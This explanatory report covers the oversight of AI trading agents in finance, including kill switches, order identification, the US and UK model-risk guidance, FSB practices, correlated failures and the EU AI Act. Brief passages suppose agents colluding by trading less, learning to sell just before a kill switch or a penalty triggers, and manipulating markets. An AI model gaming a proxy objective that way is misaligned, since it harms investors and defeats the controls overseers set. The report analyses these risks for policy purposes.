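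A trading halt would not stop the collusion on Hall's list. Dou and colleagues' algorithms colluded by trading less, which moves prices less than competition would, so their collusion would not set off a control that is triggered by sharp price moves.

Seers cites a Cambridge survey in which 52 per cent of finance firms were already using AI agents. In a survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates UK markets, 80 per cent of the 105 firms that answered in full had deployed agents (Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026)). But those agents mostly supported decisions that people made and carried out. Breeden also thought trading firms were mainly using autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, though she expected this could change quickly.

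Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* (2026) reports that MPs have criticised what they call a "wait-and-see approach" to AI in finance. The criticism has merit, because nobody can design a stop during the few minutes in which it is needed. But China's circuit breaker shows that a badly placed stop can do harm, and there is still little evidence on how real AI agents behave under stress.

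The EU's existing kill-switch requirement covers AI because the standard containing it applies to algorithms of any kind. The EU's markets authority, ESMA, published a briefing on algorithmic trading in February 2026, but such briefings guide supervision and can't change the standard.

### Which orders come from AI?

To stop AI agents without stopping other traders, an exchange has to know which orders come from the agents. EU rules require firms to mark orders generated by an algorithm and to identify the algorithm, so an exchange could in principle block one program without blocking the firm's other orders. But the mark doesn't show whether the algorithm is a language model or a fixed formula.

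It isn't obvious which orders should count as AI orders. Suppose a language model reads the morning news and decides to sell 50,000 shares, and a fixed program then splits the sale into small orders through the day. The AI made the decision but didn't place any of the orders. If a person clicks to approve the model's suggestion, the order may count as human, even if that person approves everything. A firm that expected regulators to switch off AI orders in a crisis would have a strong incentive to arrange its trading in one of these ways.

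Private investors' agents are harder still to identify, because they trade through ordinary brokerage accounts and their orders reach the exchange as the broker's. Legal 500 reports that the FCA plans to work with firms and AI laboratories on a framework covering agents' identity, what their owners have authorised them to do and who is accountable for their actions. *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (2025), an article on the Bank of England's staff blog, Bank Underground, suggests mandatory registration, which would allow an honest broker to label its customers' agents. Someone could avoid the label by giving an agent the password to a normal account, but the article argues that enforcement needn't be perfect if it makes unwanted behaviour inconvenient enough.

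The alternative is to limit behaviour regardless of identity. The US market access rule applies to an order whoever or whatever placed it, so it would have applied equally to Knight if an AI agent had sent the orders. But the rule's limits apply to one customer or one broker at a time. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, 400 agents with at most 300 shares each could cause a crash, and no sensible limit on a single customer would block a sale of 300 shares. A large broker could add up what all its customers' agents are selling and slow them down when many sell at once. This would need no new technology, only a rule requiring brokers to do it, but it would miss agents spread across many brokers.

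### Who may pull the switch?

The firm knows its own system best and can usually act first. It also has the weakest reason to. Suppose that stopping a trading program by mistake costs $50 million in lost business, and failing to stop a faulty one costs the firm $100 million and everyone else $900 million. Stopping is worthwhile when

chance of a fault × loss avoided > chance of no fault × cost of a mistaken stop.

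If the firm counts only its own losses, it should wait until a fault is at least 33 per cent likely. If it counted everyone's, it should stop at about 5 per cent. (The figures are invented, and the firm's reputation would narrow the gap.)

An exchange has a broader view, but only of its own market, and it earns fees from trading. Regulators see more markets and don't profit from trading, but they are slow. Hall told MPs that if the Bank found something worrying, it would tend to speak first to the firms involved and then to other regulators. That approach suits a risk that builds up over months. In the United States, the SEC can legally suspend all trading on an exchange, but only after the president has confirmed that he doesn't object. In an incident as fast as Knight's, 45 minutes might pass before the SEC even contacted the president.

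The practical approach is probably for regulators to decide in advance what should trigger a stop, and for computers at the firm or the exchange to carry it out, as they already do when the market falls 7 per cent. People are then more useful in deciding when to restart. Breeden doubts that a person can oversee every action an agent takes, and thinks more sophisticated governance may be needed. The trigger is the weak point. A price fall is easy to measure, but identifying "faulty AI models" requires a judgement about the cause, which took investigators months in 2010.

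The Bank Underground article proposes a different kill switch that cuts AI agents off from payment networks such as Visa and SWIFT. Agents depend on these networks, so losing access would stop them acting on a large scale. This might work against an agent that is shopping or moving money, but it is too slow for share trading, because an agent with cash at a broker can place thousands of orders before any payment is due. US share trades settle a day later, so an agent cut off in between might fail to pay for shares it had already bought, which would pass the problem on to its broker or the seller.

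### Hedges and liquidity after a stop

A kill switch cancels orders but cannot reverse completed trades. When Knight's program stopped, the firm still held billions of dollars of unwanted positions, which could still lose money.

A kill switch does more harm when it stops an agent partway through a hedge. Suppose an agent buys $100 million of shares and starts selling index futures to protect against a market fall, but the switch stops it after $60 million of futures. The firm now has $40 million of unhedged shares, and a 5 per cent fall costs it $2 million that a completed hedge would have saved. Firms in this position may all rush to finish their hedges by hand, or as soon as trading restarts. A more selective switch would allow trades that reduce the agent's risk and block those that add to it. But software would have to distinguish between them, and selling futures looks the same whether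 it completes a hedge or bets on a crash.

A kill switch for AI agents also removes buyers. Many of the orders waiting on an exchange come from automated dealers, some of which may use AI. Suppose there are orders to buy 10,000 contracts near the current price, 6,000 of them from AI agents, while AI agents are trying to sell 3,000 and other investors 5,000. With everyone trading, the buyers can absorb all 8,000. If the exchange switches off the AI agents, it removes more buying than selling. The remaining orders to buy cover only 4,000 of the 5,000 contracts that other investors want to sell, so the price falls further.

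Halting the whole market avoids an imbalance between buyers and sellers because it stops both from trading at the same time. However, it also prevents investors who need cash from selling, even if they had nothing to do with the fault that led to the halt. Slowing AI agents' orders, or capping how much each agent may trade per minute, would keep some of their buying in the market, but this works only if the limit is low enough to meaningfully reduce total selling when hundreds of agents sell at once.

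Traders would also prepare for an AI kill switch once they knew about it. Dealers who expected it to remove many other buyers might withdraw their own orders early. AI agents trained on past or simulated stops might also learn that selling just before a stop is profitable. No one has tested this. If it happened, the switch would have its own magnet effect, and keeping the trigger secret wouldn't prevent this for long if agents could infer the trigger from experience.

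## Checking models singly and testing them together

Circuit breakers and kill switches limit the damage after a system has gone wrong. *Model risk management*, the checks an organisation makes on a model before and during its use, should find the error earlier. It is most developed in banking. US supervisors issued guidance known as SR 11-7 in 2011 and replaced it in April 2026 with guidance that does not cover the newest kinds of AI.

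### What SR 11-7 asked of banks

The Federal Reserve issued SR 11-7 jointly with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted the guidance in 2017, and its *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2024) contains the text. The guidance defined a model broadly, as any method that applies theories or assumptions to data to produce a quantitative estimate. A model could cause harm if it was wrong, or if it was sound but a bank used it where it didn't belong, for instance after customers' behaviour had changed.

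The checks began with the design. Developers had to write down the model's purpose and theory, compare it with alternatives, and identify and justify any proxies in the data. They also had to test the model with extreme inputs and unusual market conditions to find where it stopped working. A suitable test for the portfolio insurers of 1987 would have been a price drop from 100 to 80 with no chance to trade in between.

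People with some independence from the developers then had to challenge the model. The Federal Reserve called this "effective challenge" and said it depended on incentives, competence and influence. Colleen Taylor, the compliance officer who objected to Robodebt, understood the problem but lacked the influence to make anyone fix it. Supervisors also warned that a model's users are less likely to question errors that favour them. Zillow's forecasts were already wrong in the second quarter of 2021, but the error produced a profit.

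Finally, banks had to keep comparing the model's forecasts with what happened, and adjust or rebuild the model if it performed badly. This catches distribution shift well, as long as outcomes are known quickly. Zillow had to wait months to learn what a house would sell for, and by then it had bought thousands more.

Comparing forecasts with outcomes is much less useful for detecting a bad proxy. The hospital risk score forecast spending accurately, so it would have passed validation unless a validator had asked whether spending was the right thing to forecast.

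Retraining, the standard remedy, can make matters worse when a prediction is performative. As the bank in the first section kept retraining its model, the forecasting error shrank to almost nothing while the bank's pricing caused half of the defaults. A validator could discover this by having the bank waive the surcharge for a small, randomly chosen group. If 10 per cent of that group defaulted and 20 per cent of everyone else did, the surcharge would be the obvious explanation.

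### The 2026 replacement

The *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which the Federal Reserve, OCC and FDIC issued on 17 April 2026, supersedes SR 11-7. It keeps independent challenge, validation and monitoring, but the agencies expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They won't criticise a bank merely for not following it, though they can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of the law. The guidance's section on developing models no longer mentions proxies or extreme inputs.

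The definition of a model is also narrower. It leaves out simple arithmetic, and rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still covers other machine learning. The table applies the new definition to systems from earlier sections, as if a large US bank had used them.

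| System | Type | Covered in 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Portfolio insurance | Fixed formula from option theory | Probably |
| The 2010 selling program | Fixed rule with no stated theory | Doubtful |
| Zillow's price forecasts | Model fitted to data | Yes |
| Robodebt's averaging | Simple arithmetic | No |
| Language-model trading agent | Agentic AI | No |

The doubtful case, the 2010 program, shows a weakness in the definition. The program relied on the theory that high trading volume means the market can absorb more sales, but nobody had to state that theory to write the rule. A bank could honestly describe such a program as theory-free and skip the check that might have exposed the assumption. Robodebt's averaging would probably have counted as a model under the 2011 definition, since it produced an estimate by assuming that income was steady.

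There is a reasonable argument for leaving out generative AI, because a checklist written for credit scores might give a bank false confidence in a trading agent. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that several participants at discussions with UK banks and insurers in late 2025 said firms couldn't keep validating generative AI by tracing how inputs lead to outputs. These participants wanted more testing, monitoring and limits on what the whole system could do.

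But the supervisors offer little to make up for the exclusion. They expect each bank to work out suitable controls from its own risk management practices, a gap that American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticises. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) promised a request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future", but the request was still only planned in July, when the consultancy CRA published *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

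In Britain, by contrast, the Bank of England's 2023 principles for model risk apply to models built with any technology and include points specific to AI. Members of the Bank's AI Consortium, a forum of firms, academics and officials, have discussed how the principles apply to generative models, their instructions and the systems that fetch documents for them (Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026)).

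### Twelve practices from the Financial Stability Board

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates national financial authorities, but its decisions are not binding. In June 2026, its *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) proposed 12 practices for banks, insurers, investment firms and other financial institutions. The practices cover all types of AI, including the agents that US supervisors left out.

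The first four concern the whole organisation: direction from the board, clear responsibilities, a framework for managing AI risks, and staff with up-to-date skills. The next six apply to each use of AI. A firm should assess how much harm that use could do, choose a suitable model, control the data, consider how far anyone can explain the results, test and monitor performance, and arrange human oversight. The last two deal with cyber security and outside suppliers.

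The Financial Stability Board (FSB) describes the practices as a menu, not an international standard. Firms can adapt them to their size and to the risk of each use. The FSB invited comments on the draft until 22 July 2026.

Several of the practices could catch errors described in earlier sections. Monitoring could detect distribution shift, and choosing a model by starting from the firm's objectives, as the FSB wants, might expose a bad proxy. Human oversight is less dependable. People improved on a language model's stock orders when they approved every one, but not when they gave only occasional guidance. Members of the AI Consortium also doubted that a person could keep up as agents move from office work to markets.

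The practices offer less protection against errors that many firms share. The twelfth comes closest to addressing such errors, under which a firm should consider whether it and others depend on the same few suppliers. That is useful, but a firm that finds such a dependence can't tell what its competitors' systems would do in a crisis.

### How every model can pass and all can fail

Under both versions of the US guidance, banks should consider *aggregate risk*, which arises when several models share data, assumptions or methods. The term covers only the models within one bank. A validator can't inspect a competitor's models, which the competitor has good commercial reasons to keep secret.

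Suppose ten banks each use a credit model with a 1 per cent chance of failing badly in any year. If the failures are independent, the chance that five or more banks suffer one in the same year is about 1 in 40 million. If all ten have bought the same model and any failure affects all of them at once, the chance is 1 in 100. Validators checking each bank's model separately would correctly report a 1 per cent risk in both cases, so their reports would not show this difference.

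In *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025), the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee said that a common weakness in widely used models could lead many lenders to misjudge the same risk and misprice loans. Trading models could also lead firms to take similar positions and sell together under stress. The committee said this can happen even when each firm manages its own risks well, because firms may lack the information or incentive to consider how their actions affect others.

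The 2026 survey of UK financial firms by the Bank and the FCA gives some idea of how much firms already share suppliers. Outside suppliers provided 53 per cent of the AI systems firms considered most important, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). The three largest cloud and computing providers accounted for 79 per cent of the provider relationships firms reported. The three largest suppliers of access to AI models accounted for 54 per cent.

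These figures don't measure correlated errors. Two banks using the same language model may behave differently because they give it different data and instructions. In Anand and colleagues' fund game, copies of DeepSeek disagreed even when their instructions were identical. Buying from different suppliers isn't a complete solution. Members of the AI Consortium noted that systems built on different models can fail together if they depend on the same infrastructure or all act too fast for anyone to intervene. The only direct way to find out whether systems will fail together is to test them, or good imitations of them, together.

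### Adding up the models' responses

A joint test needn't be complicated. Suppose that each of ten funds has a model that sells $60 million of shares for every 1 per cent fall in the market, and that every $1 billion of sales lowers prices by a further 1 per cent. A supervisor could ask each fund what its model would do after a fall, add up the answers and work out the effect on prices. The table shows what happens when bad news takes 5 per cent off the market. (All the numbers are invented.)

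| What the test includes | Feedback gain | Predicted fall |
|---|---|---|
| One fund, ignoring its price impact | 0 | 5% |
| One fund, including its price impact | 0.06 | 5.3% |
| Ten funds together | 0.6 | 12.5% |
| Fifteen funds together | 0.9 | 50% |

A validator at one fund would find the difference between the first two rows too small to worry about. The last row differs from the third only because five more funds have adopted the same strategy. The original ten funds would have no reason to check their models again, since their models have not changed.

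This test requires the funds to know how their models would respond. They can easily work this out for a fixed formula but not for a language model, which may react differently to a small change in the news or its instructions. Supervisors therefore also need to watch trading agents built on language models trade with one another.

### The Bank of England's scenarios and Project Logos

The Bank of England has two separate lines of work on AI risks, which Breeden described in a letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee on 1 April 2026 (Breeden (2026), in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*). First, Bank staff work through scenarios for how AI, including heavy investment in it, could affect the economy and financial markets. They want the Bank's stress tests, some of which cover the whole financial system, to include a wide enough range of outcomes. Second, the Bank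 is adding AI to its tests of how firms cope with cyber attacks and technical failures.

Scenario work can show whether banks have enough capital to survive a large fall in AI companies' share prices. It is less suited to discovering how AI agents would behave, because the scenario's writer usually has to assume their behaviour.

The second line of work includes Project Logos, the Bank's joint experiment with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution that serves central banks. According to BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), the researchers are building an artificial market in which language models act as portfolio managers, deciding how to divide money between investments, alongside other managers that follow fixed rules.

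Both kinds of manager will face the same controlled conditions. The researchers will record how the language models interpret information, move capital and respond to limits over time, and will look for conditions that make their decisions more or less alike. The managers with fixed rules provide a comparison. If the language models sell together more often than these managers do after the same news, the language models are the likely reason. According to a project poster, BIS's *Project Logos*, the researchers also plan to study how shared behaviour amplifies stress and which interventions might change it. They intend to produce a working prototype and a report.

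The project was still under way when the BIS last updated its page on 4 June 2026, and the page gives no results. The best evidence so far therefore comes from academic simulations such as those by Wang and Saxena and by Ross and colleagues.

The comparison will depend heavily on which fixed rules the researchers choose. If all the rule-based managers sell after a 5 per cent fall, they will herd more than almost any language model, and the language models will look safe by comparison. The researchers also need to test several models, because Wang and Saxena's results after a large sale depended heavily on which one they used. Since the project concerns portfolio managers, its results may have little bearing on crashes that take only minutes, like the one in 2010.

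Breeden's letter also raised the idea of giving trading agents objectives that take account of public policy. An agent's objective might include a penalty for selling into a falling market. If the penalty halved every fund's sales, the gain for ten funds in the table above would drop from 0.6 to 0.3, and the predicted fall from 12.5 to about 7 per cent. But a fund whose agent held back while others sold would lose money, so it would want to remove the penalty unless every fund had to apply it. The penalty would also be only a proxy for market stability, so an agent could learn to sell just before prices fell far enough to trigger it.

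### Suppliers that could bring down many firms

Britain also has a regime for *critical third parties*, companies outside finance whose services many financial firms depend on. The Treasury decides which companies to designate. The Bank, its supervisory arm and the FCA then oversee the services these companies provide, under rules published in November 2024.

The regime covers risks to financial stability from a supplier's failure or disruption to its services, so it addresses outages well. If one cloud company stopped working, dozens of banks might lose their fraud checks at the same time. The Bank of England cited recent outages at Google Cloud and Microsoft in November as examples of how one provider can affect many firms. Only a minority of firms in the 2026 survey had tested their plans for leaving a supplier.

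It is less clear that the regime would help with a model that runs perfectly but gives every customer the same bad forecast. The supplier could reasonably argue that there was no failure or disruption. Overseers could still ask for notice before a supplier updates a widely used model. AI Consortium members said that such changes often come at short notice, so a model could start behaving differently at many firms on the same day.

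The Treasury Committee wanted the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026. When Breeden replied on 1 April, more than a year after the regime began, the Treasury had not designated any providers and officials were still gathering evidence.

### How serious do officials think the risk is?

In April 2025, the Financial Policy Committee thought autonomous AI trading models were not yet widely used. A year later it found no evidence that firms were using generative or agentic AI in ways that threatened the whole system, but it expected the risks to grow, possibly quickly. Breeden repeated that assessment in her letter. Three months later she told central bankers that "our frameworks were not built to contemplate autonomous agents", according to Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules*.

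By November 2026 the committee was more worried, though mostly about cyber attacks and operational failures. It said recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control both single agents and groups of interacting agents. It still judged the UK financial system resilient.

That month, Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, warned that trading models could herd and that self-learning algorithms could manipulate markets, the news outlet CNA reported. He also worried that AI agents acting for ordinary customers could speed up a bank run by withdrawing deposits very quickly. If each agent were right to move its owner's money, checking the agents one at a time would find nothing wrong, but their combined withdrawals could still make the bank fail.

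In the Federal Reserve's latest survey of its contacts, 87 per cent named AI as a significant risk to the financial system. That figure is weak evidence about the risk from trading agents, because the contacts' concerns included cyber attacks, the way AI companies borrow and a fall in share prices if AI profits disappoint.

The UK survey is better evidence of how much freedom firms give their agents. It had 196 respondents, but most detailed findings come from the 105 that answered in full. Although 80 per cent had deployed agents, only 2 per cent had given any of them broad autonomy, according to Lewis Silkin. Fewer than 10 per cent used or planned to use agents to execute trades, make payments or approve decisions about customers.

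These figures support the view that the risk from regulated firms' trading agents is currently low. But 2 per cent of 105 firms is about two, and the survey's averages give a small lender the same weight as a global bank. The ten largest users accounted for 62 per cent of the AI systems that firms considered most important, so one or two large firms could matter more than the percentage suggests. Legal 500 points out that the results describe only the firms that took part. They also don't cover private investors' own agents.

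### Have regulators waited too long?

Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026) reports that Breeden rejected the Treasury Committee's charge of a "wait-and-see" approach and pointed to the simulations and scenario work. Her letter, which the committee published on 16 April, also listed the 2023 principles on model risk, surveys of firms, the AI Consortium and work with regulators abroad.

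The Bank is responding to the problem, but most of what Breeden listed is information-gathering. The committee had asked for AI-specific stress tests, and the Bank offered to include AI scenarios in its broader tests. It has not set firms a pass-or-fail test on AI herding.

There is a good argument for finding out more before imposing a requirement. Nobody yet knows which features of an agent cause herding, and a requirement based on a guess could push every firm towards the same supposedly safe design. The Bank could still meet the committee's concern by deciding in advance what evidence would make it act, such as autonomous agents reaching a given share of trading. That would make it harder for the Bank to keep postponing a decision as firms gave their agents more freedom.

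### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies to many industries and sets its strictest duties for uses it lists as high-risk. These uses include safety components in electricity, gas, water and road traffic systems, credit assessments of individuals, and decisions about essential public benefits. Trading in financial markets is not on the list, so an AI agent that trades shares falls outside these duties, though the EU's separate rules on algorithmic trading still apply.

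The item on infrastructure covers only safety components, which protect people or equipment. A model that cuts off power to an overloaded line would probably count, but one that forecasts demand or looks for the cheapest way to run power stations might not, even though a bad forecast can strain a grid.

Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks throughout a system's life, document how it works, keep records of its operation and design it so that people can oversee it. Three of the more detailed duties bear directly on the errors in this history:

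- Developers must examine their assumptions about what the data measure. This is the question that would have exposed health spending as a poor proxy for illness.
- If a system keeps learning in use, its developer must reduce the risk that biased outputs distort the data it learns from later. That could catch some performative predictions, although a bank that retrains its model once a year might argue that the rule doesn't apply.
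- Developers must monitor their systems after sale and, where relevant, analyse how they interact with other AI systems.

The last duty goes further than bank supervisors' guidance, because the other systems may belong to someone else. But a developer may know little about how its customers' competitors behave, and the duty doesn't cover the trading agents it would help most with.

The EU has postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed here. Until then, companies and public bodies can sell and use such systems without meeting these duties, though other laws, such as data protection law, still apply.

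### AI in industrial control systems

In December 2025, cyber security agencies from the United States, Australia and several other countries also issued *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which gives non-binding advice to people who run physical equipment. *Operational technology* means the computers that control machines such as pumps, valves and generators.

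The agencies want operators to understand how AI can fail, consider whether they need it, test and govern it, and keep human oversight and a safe way of running the plant if the AI fails. They advise against relying on language models for safety decisions. They also warn that a model can become less accurate as equipment or conditions change (distribution shift).

This would help with the neural network from the section on electricity grids that sent 304 MW down a line with a 300 MW limit. A separate fixed control could block the instruction however the network produced it, and an operator could return to the slower, exact calculation.

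A fallback that is safe for one site can endanger the grid when many sites use it at once. In Northern Virginia in 2024, the data centres that switched to backup power were following their own safety procedures, and together they removed about 1,500 MW of demand. Hundreds of sites with the same AI controller could also endanger the grid if a faulty update made them all fall back to the same emergency setting, even if every site had passed its operator's test. Grid operators would need to know those settings and simulate all the sites falling back at once, as NERC has asked grid companies to do for data centres.
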